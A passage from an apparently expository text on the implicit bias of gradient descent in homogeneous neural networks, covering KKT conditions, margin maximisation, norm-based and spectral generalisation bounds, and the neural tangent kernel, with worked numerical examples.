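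The second row shows the problem with inactive neurons. A two-layer linear network depends on its weights only through the vectors uⱼ = vⱼwⱼ, and the smallest squared norm of weights that produce uⱼ is 2‖uⱼ‖. Minimising Σ‖uⱼ‖ under the margin constraints is a convex problem. At a neuron with non-zero weights, the KKT conditions of the original problem imply those of the convex one. At a zero neuron they reduce to 0 = 0, whereas the convex problem also requires that activating the neuron would not reduce the objective. For example, suppose a diagonal network is trained on the single example (1, 2) with label +1, and its second neuron starts at zero. That neuron stays at zero and the limit has squared norm 2, although using only the second neuron would give a squared norm of 1.

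In a ReLU network the constraints on uⱼ are linear only while no neuron switches on or off at a training example, so the same reasoning gives only a local optimum. With three diagonal layers even the reduced problem is non-convex, because the squared norm needed to produce a linear weight β is proportional to |β|^(2/3), which favours putting all the weight on one coordinate. If all weights start at 1 and the only example is (1, 1), symmetry keeps the coordinates equal and the squared norm ends at 3.78, although using only one coordinate would give 3.

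### Linearly separable, symmetric data

We can prove more than the KKT conditions by following training from its start. Lyu and colleagues did this for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU activations φ, which multiply negative inputs by a slope α between 0 and 1. Their data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x is in the training set with label y, −x is in it with label −y.

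On such data, a network with the largest normalised margin computes a linear function. For any network f, the function (f(x) − f(−x))/2 is linear, since φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. A network of twice the width and the same norm computes this function by pairing each neuron with its mirror image, and on symmetric data its margin is no smaller than f's. Lyu and colleagues proved that every network with the largest normalised margin computes a multiple of w*·x, where w* is the linear max-margin direction.

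They then proved that gradient flow finds this network from a small enough random initialisation, in three phases:

1. While the output is near zero, every example has about the same weight in the gradient, and each neuron evolves independently. Its growth is fastest along the average of yᵢxᵢ, so every neuron aligns with that vector or its opposite.
2. From then on the whole network behaves like one with two neurons, one for each direction.
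3. The two neurons turn towards w* and −w*.

The argument fails if all m neurons end up on the same side, which has probability 2^(−(m−1)), or 0.2% for ten neurons. The theorem also requires mild technical conditions and does not specify how small the initialisation must be. When it applies, the bounds for linear classifiers also hold for the network at any width. Adding the mirrored examples does not change w*, so we can count only the original examples in the leave-one-out bound r²/(γ²(n + 1)).

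The analysis of the early phase is necessary because even symmetric data can have KKT points with nonlinear boundaries and smaller margins. Every KKT direction has the largest margin if the data meet a stricter condition, which is that each training example, used alone as a linear classifier, perfectly separates the whole set.

The result is fragile without symmetry. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable data set and add three examples with label +1. One is far away at Hw*, and the other two are at εw* ± Ku, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w*, H and K are large, and ε is small. The distant point pulls the early average towards w*, so the neurons align with w* or −w*. The other two points become the support vectors. A neuron along w* has slope 1 on these two points, while a neuron along −w* has only slope α, so the first outgrows the second. Gradient flow from a small initialisation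 then ends, with probability 1 − 2^(−m), at a single leaky ReLU neuron, which has a straight decision boundary.

This classifier is too simple to have the largest margin. Adding two small neurons along u and −u would raise the output on the two support vectors while increasing the norm only slightly. The straight boundary is the right shape if the true rule is linear, but if the true boundary is curved, the network does worse on new data, although it has enough neurons to represent the curve.

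### What a vanishing penalty reaches

Suppose we instead minimise ℒ(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where ℒ is the total training loss. The minimisers form the regularisation path as λ shrinks to zero. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for the logistic loss and any homogeneous network that can separate the data, the normalised margin of the global minimiser approaches the largest value the architecture allows as λ shrinks. This extends Rosset and colleagues' result for linear classifiers.

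The proof is much easier than for gradient flow. With the exponential loss, let the minimiser have norm N and normalised margin γ, and let γ* be the largest normalised margin. The max-margin network, scaled to norm N, has the same penalty, so its loss cannot be lower than the minimiser's. The minimiser's loss is at least exp(−γNᴸ), and the other network's is at most n exp(−γ*Nᴸ). Hence

γ ≥ γ* − (ln n)/Nᴸ.

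As λ tends to zero, so does the loss, which forces N to infinity and closes the gap. When n = 60,000, γ*Nᴸ ≥ 22 guarantees at least half of the largest margin, and γ*Nᴸ ≥ 110 guarantees at least nine tenths. In the first case the loss is at most about 1/n, so a penalty that shrinks like a power of n is weak enough to guarantee a constant fraction of the largest margin.

Adding neurons cannot reduce γ*, the largest margin over the whole architecture, because the new neurons' weights could be set to zero. Wei and colleagues combine this with a norm-based bound that does not depend on width, and conclude that a wider network can have a better generalisation guarantee.

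With a penalty, the difficulty is finding the global minimiser. In the example of Vardi and colleagues, a penalty would shrink the second neuron's weights without changing their direction, so gradient flow on the penalised loss would leave the neuron inactive and still miss the better solution. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds the global minimum in polynomially many steps, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks with activations smoother than ReLU.

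### One-dimensional inputs: counting linear pieces

*On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) bounds the test error without using the margin. This is sensible because gradient flow does not always maximise the margin. With only two training inputs, 4 and −4, both labelled +1, it can converge to a network of squared norm 2 when a squared norm of 1 is enough for the same margin.

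Safran and colleagues studied inputs that are single numbers, with a true label that changes sign at most r times along the line. The trained network is a sum of k terms vⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ), so its graph consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, with up to one kink per neuron. They proved that once the total training loss falls below 1, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces, whatever the width k and the initialisation.

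The KKT conditions for neuron j are

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢ,

where the sums run over the examples on which the neuron is active. Its kink is at −bⱼ/wⱼ, and vⱼ cancels from this ratio. Two neurons that are active on the same examples therefore have their kinks at the same place. Only examples with margin exactly 1 have λᵢ > 0. Between two neighbours among them, all neurons that switch on from left to right share one kink and all that switch off share another, so the gap contains at most two kinks, however many neurons there are.

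The number of gaps could still grow with n, so the proof also limits how many of them can have a non-constant output. On a stretch of the positive half-line where all labels are +1, the output is exactly 1 at each margin-1 example. To rise above 1 between two such examples and return, it needs a kink where the slope decreases. Safran and colleagues compare the KKT conditions of different neurons to show that a stretch has at most two such kinks. Dips below 1 also require such kinks, apart from one possible dip at the end. The output is therefore constant across all but at most seven gaps, so a stretch has at most 30 kinks. Adding up the stretches and the spaces between them gives a total of at most 32r + 66 kinks.

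A class of functions with order r pieces can separate only order r points in every possible way, so classical theory applies. With probability at least 1 − δ the limiting network has test error at most ε if

n ≥ C(r ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

for a universal constant C. The error thus falls like r/n, up to a logarithm, and neither the width nor the margin enters.

A separate theorem, with less natural conditions, proves that the loss falls below the threshold. The inputs must lie in [−R, R] and have bounded density. The width must be at least 6144 R⁴ ln(48r/δ)/ρ, where ρ is the length of the shortest interval with a constant label. For R = 1, ρ = 0.1, r = 3 and δ = 0.1, that is about 450,000 neurons, though the number does not grow with n. The initial hidden weights must also be very large, with a standard deviation that grows at least as fast as n², and the output weights must be correspondingly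 small.

The count of linear pieces holds only in the limit. At a finite time, gradient flow has reached an approximate KKT point, as *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes it, and the kinks that will eventually merge can still be separate.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, found that adding a skip connection, a term a₀x + b₀ whose two parameters do not count towards the norm, can make every KKT point globally optimal. If the labels switch at least three times, and the first two same-label stretches lie at negative inputs and the last two at positive ones, every KKT point has the smallest norm possible at any width. With hidden biases included in the norm, the optimal function is unique. It passes through ±1 on either side of each label switch and has one kink in each stretch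 between switches. For three switches this gives 3 linear pieces, compared with the earlier bound of 163.

The improvement comes from the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Reversing a neuron changes the output only by a straight line, which the skip connection can absorb without increasing the norm. This allows reductions in the norm that are not available without the skip connection. For inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels and biases left out of the norm, Drabik and colleagues find KKT points where half the squared norm is 11 and 7, while the minimum is 6. Neither of these two suboptimal points remains when the skip connection is added.

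Gradient flow without a penalty may not benefit, however, because the skip connection breaks homogeneity and drops out of the limiting problem in Cai and colleagues' extension of Lyu and Li's theorem. Drabik and colleagues do prove that, for a weak enough penalty, every stationary point of the penalised logistic loss that classifies all the training data correctly is a global minimiser. This largely removes the obstacle to using the regularisation path in this one-dimensional setting.

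### Nearly orthogonal data: a network that acts like a linear classifier

In many dimensions there is no ordering of the inputs to exploit, but examples can be nearly orthogonal, and this also makes the KKT conditions easy to solve. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, call a training set p-orthogonal if

(smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) ≥ p R² n · (largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| for i ≠ j),

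where R² is the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared length. They study two-layer leaky ReLU networks in which half of the output weights are 1/√m, the other half are −1/√m, and only the hidden weights train. If p is at least 3/α³, every KKT point has a linear decision boundary. Gradient flow reaches such a point from any initialisation and at any width.

We can see why from the KKT condition for neuron j with output weight aⱼ:

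wⱼ = aⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢφ′ᵢⱼxᵢ,

where φ′ᵢⱼ is 1 or α, depending on whether wⱼ·xᵢ is positive or negative. When we take the inner product with a training input xₖ, the term i = k outweighs all the others together, so the sign of wⱼ·xₖ is that of aⱼyₖ. All neurons with positive output weight therefore have the same slopes on every example, and hence the same weight vector u. All those with negative output weight share another vector v. The network's output is a positive multiple of φ(u·x) − φ(v·x), and since φ is strictly increasing, its sign is that of (u − v)·x.

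The vector u − v is a combination of the yᵢxᵢ with positive coefficients. For inputs of equal length, the largest coefficient is at most about 1/α² times the smallest when p is large. For the linear max-margin classifier, this ratio tends to 1, so the classifier is close to the unweighted average of the yᵢxᵢ. An ordinary ReLU corresponds to α = 0, where the required p becomes infinite and φ is no longer strictly increasing.

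Such an average can overfit benignly. Suppose xᵢ = ỹᵢμ + zᵢ, where ỹᵢ is the correct label, μ is a fixed vector and zᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of d coordinates. Let n = 100, d = 10,000,000 and ‖μ‖ = 100, and let 10 of the 100 training labels yᵢ be wrong. The classifier's weight vector w, the sum of the yᵢxᵢ divided by 80, is then μ plus a noise vector. On a training example with a wrong label, μ contributes −10,000 to y w·x, but the example's own noise contributes about 125,000, so the classifier fits the wrong label along with all the correct ones. On a new example, μ contributes 10,000 towards the correct label and the noise contributes only about ±400, so the classifier almost always predicts the correct label.

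We estimate that the largest normalised margin is only about 3% larger than it would be with random labels, so the margin bound is vacuous here, as it is in Shamir's linear setting.

Frei and colleagues prove two versions of the result for KKT points of the network. In one, the inputs are Gaussian, the sign of the first coordinate determines the label, and that coordinate has variance d^ρ with ρ between ½ and 1, while the others have variance 1. If noise flips labels at rate η and d is at least of order n^(1/(1−ρ)), the test error is at most η plus a term of order d^((1−2ρ)/2), up to logarithms. For ρ = ¾ and d = n⁴ the excess is of order 1/n. In the other version the inputs form k nearly orthogonal clusters, and the excess is at most

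exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Ck²d)),

where μ is now the shortest cluster centre. The second rate is exponential because clusters keep most inputs away from the boundary, whereas a Gaussian coordinate is often close to zero.

The noise rate must stay below 0.49α². That allows 12% wrong labels for α = 0.5 but only 0.5% for α = 0.1, although the linear max-margin classifier tolerates up to 49% on the same data.

The assumption on the dimension is even more restrictive. For inputs in random directions, ‖xᵢ‖² is about d and xᵢ·xⱼ about √d, so p-orthogonality requires d to be at least p²n². MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 coordinates each. A data set of that size would need more than 30 billion coordinates even for p = 3.

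Work on regression with the squared loss relies on a similar condition. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow finds the minimum-norm fit when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this condition as restrictive and rare in practice, and instead assume random inputs whose effective dimension is at least of order n². Under this assumption, gradient descent on models with one or two ReLU neurons ends close to the minimum-norm fit but not at it. The distance is of order √(n/d) when all coordinates have variance 1.

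## From a network's margin to its test error: norm-based bounds

The KKT conditions gave bounds on test error only for special data, such as one-dimensional or nearly orthogonal inputs. For a deep network on other data, we can put the margin reached in training into a bound that covers every network with that margin. The argument is the same as for linear classifiers, except that a product of layer norms replaces the length of the weight vector.

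We consider an L-layer ReLU network with one output and no biases,

f(θ; x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ( … σ(W₁x))),

where σ replaces negative entries by zero. Let P be the product of the Frobenius norms of the L weight matrices, and let B now be the largest length of an input.

### The complexity of a deep ReLU network

ReLU lets positive factors through unchanged, so we can rescale every layer to norm 1 and multiply the output by P at the end. It is therefore enough to study networks whose layers all have Frobenius norm at most 1. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, proved that the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most

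B(√(2L ln 2) + 1)/√n.

The network's width does not appear in the bound, and its depth appears only as a square root. For linear classifiers with weight vectors of length at most 1, the corresponding bound is B/√n.

The proof fixes random signs εᵢ and strips off the layers one at a time, starting from the output.

1. Let hᵢ be the output of the last hidden layer on example i. The best output weights point along the sum Σ εᵢhᵢ, so we need to bound the length of this sum.
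2. Each neuron in the hidden layer contributes to the squared length in proportion to the squared norm of its incoming weights. These squared norms add up to at most 1, so the largest total comes from giving the whole norm to the best single neuron. This is why the width drops out.
3. The contraction principle removes the ReLU from that neuron. The length of the sum involves an absolute value, and covering both signs costs a factor of 2.

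Repeating the last two steps reaches the inputs, where the expectation of ‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖ is at most B√n. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) had already used this layer-by-layer method, but in their bound the factors of 2 multiplied to 2^(L−1).

Golowich and colleagues avoid this by working with an exponential. For any λ > 0, the expected largest correlation is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the expected exponential of λ times that correlation. The factors of 2 are now inside the logarithm, so they add only (L ln 2)/λ. The rest is at most B√n + λB²n/2, and choosing the best λ and then dividing by n gives the stated bound. For ten layers, this reduces a factor of 512 to 4.7. For three layers, the factors are 4 and 3.0, and for two layers the older bound is slightly better.

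### From the normalised margin to a bound on test error

Let q_min be the smallest qᵢ, which is the margin. Rescaling every layer to norm 1 changes the margin to q_min/P. No layer can lengthen a vector by more than a factor of its Frobenius norm, so no output exceeds BP, and q_min/(BP) is at most 1.

Gradient descent increases a slightly different ratio, q_min/‖θ‖ᴸ. The squared layer norms add up to ‖θ‖², and their geometric mean cannot exceed their arithmetic mean, so

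P² ≤ (‖θ‖²/L)ᴸ, which gives P ≤ L^(−L/2) ‖θ‖ᴸ.

We can therefore define a relative margin

g = (normalised margin) × L^(L/2)/B,

which is at most q_min/(BP) and hence at most 1. It does not change if we rescale the parameters or the inputs.

From here the steps are the same as for linear classifiers. For a value of g fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network with at least that relative margin satisfies

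test error ≤ 2(√(2L ln 2) + 1)/(g√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

We can also allow a fraction S of the training examples to fall short of the margin if we add S to the right-hand side.

For three layers and 50,000 training examples, the main term is 0.027/g. With g = 0.1 it is about 0.27, a nonvacuous guarantee for a network of any width. With g = 0.001 it is about 27, which is vacuous, and reducing it to one half would take about 150 million examples. The confidence term is only 0.005 for δ = 0.05.

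We do not know g before training, so we again use the list of margins from the linear case. If neighbouring values in the list differ by a factor of 1.1, an observed g of 0.1 gives a complete bound of 0.30. Golowich and colleagues recommend the same method because practical training does not constrain the norms beforehand.

This bound separates true from random labels in the same way as the linear one. By the same averaging argument, the largest relative margin attainable with random labels is at most (√(2L ln 2) + 1)/√n in expectation, or 0.014 in the example. The main term is then 2, and it falls to one half only if the relative margin is four times as large, about 0.054. Premise 3 therefore requires data on which a network can reach a relative margin well above the largest attainable with random labels.

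### What training guarantees

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky noted in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) that nobody had yet shown that stochastic gradient descent returns networks with large margins. Lyu and Li proved part of this for gradient flow. If the total loss is below the perfect-fit threshold at time t₀, the smoothed margin γ̃ does not decrease from then on, so g is at least L^(L/2) γ̃(t₀)/B at every later time. A bound computed at t₀ therefore remains valid however long training continues.

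Since their theorem also holds with the product of layer norms in the denominator, we can work directly with

ln(1/ℒ)/(BP),

which never exceeds q_min/(BP) and requires only the training loss and the layer norms. For example, suppose inputs have length 1, each of three layers has Frobenius norm 5, and the total loss is 0.001. The ratio is 6.9/125 = 0.055, and with 50,000 examples the main term is 0.49. This is barely better than guessing, but it covers the rest of the run.

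The argument does not guarantee that this ratio becomes large. Gradient flow may stop at a KKT point with a small margin, and even the best network may have a small g because of its layers' singular values. A layer multiplies a vector's length by the layer's full Frobenius norm only if the matrix has rank 1 and the vector lies in the right direction. If the two hidden layers of a three-layer network each have 100 equal singular values, each can multiply a vector's length by at most a tenth of the layer's Frobenius norm. Then g is at most 0.01 and the main term is at least 2.7 with 50,000 examples, whatever the data.

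### Balance between the layers

Replacing P by L^(−L/2)‖θ‖ᴸ loses nothing when all the layers have the same norm. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, explain why gradient flow approaches this situation. For ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear activations, and for any differentiable loss, the flow conserves the difference

‖W_j‖² − ‖W_{j+1}‖²

between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers. The same holds at each hidden neuron, for the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. The constancy of v₁² − ‖w₁‖² in the two-neuron counterexample was a case of this.

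The reason is again Euler's identity, which makes the squared norms of all the layers change at the same rate.

On a separable training set, the layers' norms grow without limit while the differences between their squares stay fixed. For example, if three layers start with squared norms 10, 20 and 60, L^(−L/2)‖θ‖ᴸ is initially 1.5 times P, but only 1.02 times P after each squared norm has grown by 100. With a small initialisation, the layers are nearly balanced from the start.

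Gradient descent takes finite steps, so conservation is only approximate. In each step, the terms of first order in the step size η cancel between layers, leaving η² times the difference between the two layers' squared gradient norms. Du and colleagues proved that the imbalance stays small when a low-rank matrix is factorised into two factors with steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t, but they gave no such proof for deep networks. The bound on test error still holds under an imbalance, because P never exceeds L^(−L/2)‖θ‖ᴸ. The imbalance only makes g smaller than q_min/(BP).

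Neyshabur and colleagues had pointed out that we can also balance a ReLU network by hand, because multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. A limit on P and the corresponding limit on ‖θ‖ therefore allow the same functions.

Du and colleagues' conservation law also holds for layers with shared or missing weights, such as convolutional layers, if each free parameter is counted once. But the bound of Golowich and colleagues uses the full weight matrix, in which a shared weight appears many times. A filter applied at 28 × 28 positions appears 784 times, so the matrix has 28 times the Frobenius norm of the filter, ignoring the edges of the image. A relative margin computed from ‖θ‖ would be too large by a factor of 28 for each such layer, so for convolutional networks we have to compute P from the matrices themselves.

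### Bounds with spectral norms

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm, and for a matrix of rank r it can be up to √r times smaller. The product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes, so it is a natural measure of the network's complexity.

Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound based on this product. Write sⱼ for the spectral norm of layer j, and bⱼ for the sum of the lengths of its rows, where each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Their spectral complexity is

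R = s₁ ⋯ s_L · (Σ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

and the main term of the bound is of order BR/(q_min √n), up to logarithms of n and the width. The bound also covers problems with many classes without any explicit dependence on their number.

The proof replaces the infinite set of networks with a finite list. It approximates each weight matrix by one from a list whose length depends on bⱼ and the desired accuracy. An approximation error in one layer grows by at most a factor of sₖ in each later layer k. The sum of these errors determines how fine each list of matrices must be, and the product of the lengths of these lists bounds the number of networks in the finite list.

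Bartlett and colleagues also let bⱼ measure a layer's distance from a fixed reference matrix, such as the identity matrix for a residual network. The reference helps when training moves the weights only a little, but it matters less and less late in training, when the weights grow without limit.

Each ratio bⱼ/sⱼ is at least 1, so R is at least L^(3/2) times the product of spectral norms. As Golowich and colleagues observe, the bound therefore becomes trivial once the depth reaches about the cube root of n, even if that product stays constant. The ratio can also grow with width. An h × h matrix with orthogonal rows of length 1 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √h, and its b is h.

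The table gives the factor that multiplies B s₁ ⋯ s_L/(q_min √n) in each of the three bounds, before uniform convergence doubles it, for two extreme cases. In the thin network, each layer has one active neuron with one non-zero incoming weight. In the orthogonal network, every hidden layer is a 100 × 100 matrix with orthogonal rows of equal length. The figures for Bartlett and colleagues omit constants and logarithms, so only their growth can be compared with that of the others.

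| Bound | Thin, 3 layers | Thin, 10 layers | Orthogonal, 3 layers | Orthogonal, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 4 | 512 | 400 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Golowich and colleagues | 3.0 | 4.7 | 300 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 5.2 | 32 | 290 | 2,700 |

Neither of the newer bounds is always better. The Frobenius bound is well suited to layers close to rank 1. The spectral bound is far better for deep networks whose layers have many singular values of similar size, because it adds one term for each layer's spread over its singular values, whereas the Frobenius product multiplies the effects of that spread across layers.

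We cannot drop the correction factor from R and keep only the product of spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues proved that if we limit only the spectral norms, the complexity can exceed a bound based on that product alone by a factor of √h, where h is the width. If we limit the Frobenius norms instead, the complexity can still be of order BP/√n, so their upper bound is tight apart from its dependence on depth. For networks of more than one layer, the construction in their proof uses an activation that acts on several coordinates together, so the result does not directly apply to ReLU networks.

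The factor √L may be unnecessary. A network with one neuron per layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU neuron, however deep it is. Golowich and colleagues used this idea to remove the explicit dependence on depth. If P is not much larger than the product of spectral norms, then in a very deep network some early layer must be close to rank 1. Everything after that layer depends on a single number, so the network is close to a shallow one followed by a function of one variable. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) notes that the resulting bound decays more slowly with the number of examples. The main factor becomes n^(−1/4) instead of √(L/n). Even if we ignore logarithms, this is an improvement at n = 50,000 only for networks of more than about 220 layers.

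P usually grows exponentially with depth. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, P is 8 for three layers and about 1,000 for ten. The bound remains useful only if the margin grows with P. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* that, on some data, no bound polynomial in the inverse margin can succeed.

### Why gradient descent does not directly control the spectral bound

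Lyu and Li's theorem concerns the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of all the parameters, which combines the layers' Frobenius norms. Since spectral norms are never larger than Frobenius norms, a lower bound on q_min/P is also a lower bound on q_min/(s₁ ⋯ s_L). But the other factor in R depends on the ratios bⱼ/sⱼ, and no result about gradient flow rules out that these grow while the normalised margin increases.

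We can still derive a guarantee by comparing norms. A layer with h neurons has bⱼ ≤ √h ‖W_j‖. If we move the product of spectral norms inside the sum in R and replace each of them by the Frobenius norm, we get

R ≤ L^(3/2) √h P.

For three layers of width 100, the factor in front of P is 52 in the spectral bound and 3.0 in the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which has no further logarithms. So if we know only the Frobenius margin, the spectral bound gives the weaker guarantee. We see its advantage only when we measure the spectral norms and row lengths of the trained network.

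Changing the optimiser to Muon solves only part of the problem. Muon favours a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, so it controls the product s₁ ⋯ s_L, but not the row lengths. The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues shows that any bound based on the spectral norms alone must depend on the width.

### A stability bound for stochastic gradient descent

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) also uses homogeneity to bound the gap between training and test performance. Its argument uses stability, like Schliserman and Koren's first bound for linear classifiers, and does not involve the margin.

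Schliserman and Koren used convexity to keep two runs on slightly different training sets from drifting apart. In a neural network, each step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + βηₜ, where β measures the curvature of the loss and ηₜ is the step size. Over many steps, the distance can therefore grow by a factor of about exp(β Σηₜ). Earlier analyses needed step sizes that shrink like 1/t to keep this factor at most polynomial in the number of steps. Practitioners rarely shrink step sizes that fast because it makes training slow.

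Ma and colleagues observe that only the direction of the weights affects the classification. If the network is homogeneous of order L and the weights w have norm ‖w‖, a step of size η moves the direction as much as a step of size

η ‖w‖^(L−2)

would on the unit sphere. They choose the loss max(0, −y f), which is zero for a correctly classified example and grows in proportion to the output on a mistake. Mistakes make the weights shrink under this loss, so with L > 2 the effective step is smaller than the nominal one. The nominal steps can then be of order t^((L−4)/2), or 1/√t for L = 3, while the effective steps still shrink like 1/t.

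After T steps, the expected gap between test and training loss, both computed with the weights rescaled to norm 1, is at most

(1 + 1/a) (Gb)^(1/(a+1)) T^(a/(a+1))/n.

Here G is the largest length of the loss gradient on the unit sphere. The other constants are

a = 4c(M + β/L)/m and b = 8c(G + κn)/(Lm),

where M is the largest possible loss on the sphere, m is the lowest expected loss that any weights on the sphere achieve, κ measures how far the loss is from being smooth, and c ≥ 1 depends on the step sizes. The theorem establishes that suitable step sizes exist and does not cover every schedule of the stated order.

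Since M is at least m, a is at least 4. For a smooth loss, the bound tends to zero only if T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/a). This allows more than one pass through the data, but often not many more. One of the paper's examples has m = 1, M = 2.83, G = 8.5, β = 17 and L = 3, which gives a = 34 even with c = 1. With these constants and 50,000 training examples, the bound is 0.88 after one pass and about 8 after ten. The bound after ten passes is vacuous, because the loss in this example always lies between 1 and 2.83.

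The assumptions also rule out the case where margins matter. Ma and colleagues require m to be positive, which they expect when labels are noisy, and the training loss to stay above m/2 throughout training. A network that classifies every training example correctly has zero training loss, so the theorem stops applying before the margin becomes positive. In the theorem's setting, the weights also shrink during training, whereas gradient descent on the logistic loss maximises the margin only if the weight norm grows without limit.

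Another problem is that m is zero for an ordinary multi-layer network, regardless of label noise. We can set the output layer to zero and give the other layers a total norm of 1, which makes both the output and the loss zero on every input. The proof seems to need only that the training loss stays above some positive constant throughout training, and the condition may be better stated that way.

The same example shows that this loss can be small even when the error rate is high. A network whose outputs are all close to zero has a loss close to zero even if half of its predictions are wrong. To get a bound on errors from a bound on the loss, we would again need to know that most outputs are on the correct side of zero and some distance from it, which is a condition on the margin.

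## Bounds for training near initialisation: the neural tangent kernel

The norm-based bounds depend on a margin that nobody can guarantee before training. We can predict much more for very wide networks, because gradient descent can fit the training data while changing each neuron's weights only slightly. Over such small changes the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so the theory of linear classifiers applies again, with the network's gradients as the features.

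### Why a wide network behaves like a linear model

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons,

f(W; x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x),

on inputs of length 1. The output weights aⱼ are random signs that stay fixed. Each wⱼ starts at a random Gaussian vector with variance 1 in every coordinate, and gradient descent trains only these hidden weights, which together form W. Near the starting point W(0), the first-order Taylor approximation is

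f(W; x) ≈ f(W(0); x) + ∇f(W(0); x)·(W − W(0)).

This is linear in W, though not in x. The gradient ∇f(W(0); x) plays the role of a feature vector. It has one block for each neuron, equal to aⱼx/√m if the neuron is active on x and zero otherwise. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such feature vectors. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 and showed that, in the limit of infinite width, it approaches a fixed kernel that stays constant during training. For our network the limit is

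K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′))/(2π),

which is x·x′ times the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. It equals 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for orthogonal ones.

The linear approximation is wrong only where a neuron switches on or off. Suppose no neuron moves farther than r/√m, so W moves a total distance of at most r. A neuron can switch on or off at x only if wⱼ(0)·x, which is a standard Gaussian, lies within r/√m of zero. On average, at most 0.8r√m neurons meet this condition, and each adds an error of at most r/m, so the total error is at most about 0.8r²/√m. With r = 10 and a million neurons, this is 0.08, whereas the linear term can change the output by about 7.

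On separable data with the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit, so every network of finite width eventually leaves the region where the linear approximation is accurate. A wider network can train for longer before this happens.

Deep networks are also nearly linear around their starting point if they are wide enough. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, bound the mean squared gap between a deep ReLU network and its linear approximation by m^(−1/3) times a polynomial in the depth and the training time. They use this to show that gradient descent on such networks matches the best possible rate for kernel methods in regression with the squared loss. The excess error is of order n^(−2β/(2β+c)), where β measures the smoothness of the target function and c, which is between 0 and 1, measures the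 capacity of the kernel. For β = c = 1 this is n^(−2/3). The width must grow polynomially with the depth, the input dimension and n.

### A bound computed from the labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, applied the linear approximation to classification, again training with the squared loss. Let H be the n × n matrix of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ), let λ₀ be its smallest eigenvalue, and let y be the vector of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of a wide enough network is at most

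√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y/n)

plus a term of order √(ln(n/(λ₀δ))/n).

The main term is the linear bound from the background section, applied to the NTK features. Gradient descent on the squared loss of a linear model, started from zero, finds the shortest weight vector that fits all the labels. For the NTK features this vector has squared length yᵀH⁻¹y, and a wide network moves about the same distance from W(0). The feature vectors have length 1/√2, so linear functions with weight vectors no longer than this have Rademacher complexity at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)). The uniform convergence bound contains twice the Rademacher complexity, so the main term is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

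We can therefore compute the main term without training a network. For random labels, yᵀH⁻¹y has mean equal to the trace of H⁻¹, which is at least 2n because every diagonal entry of H is 1/2. The quantity under the root is at least 4 on average, so the bound is vacuous. If y = β·x for some vector β of length 1, Arora and colleagues show that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 for every n, so the main term is at most about 4.2/√n. They prove similar bounds for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

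In experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, the main term of the bound rose almost in step with the test error as more of the labels were replaced with random ones. The eigenvectors of H also explain why networks take longer to fit random labels. At each step, the unfitted part of y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while the random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them.

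This bound is closely related to a margin bound. A weight vector that fits labels of ±1 exactly has margin 1, so the largest normalised margin on the NTK features is at least 1/√(yᵀH⁻¹y). It can be larger because a margin classifier is only constrained to have y f ≥ 1, so y f can exceed 1 on easy examples.

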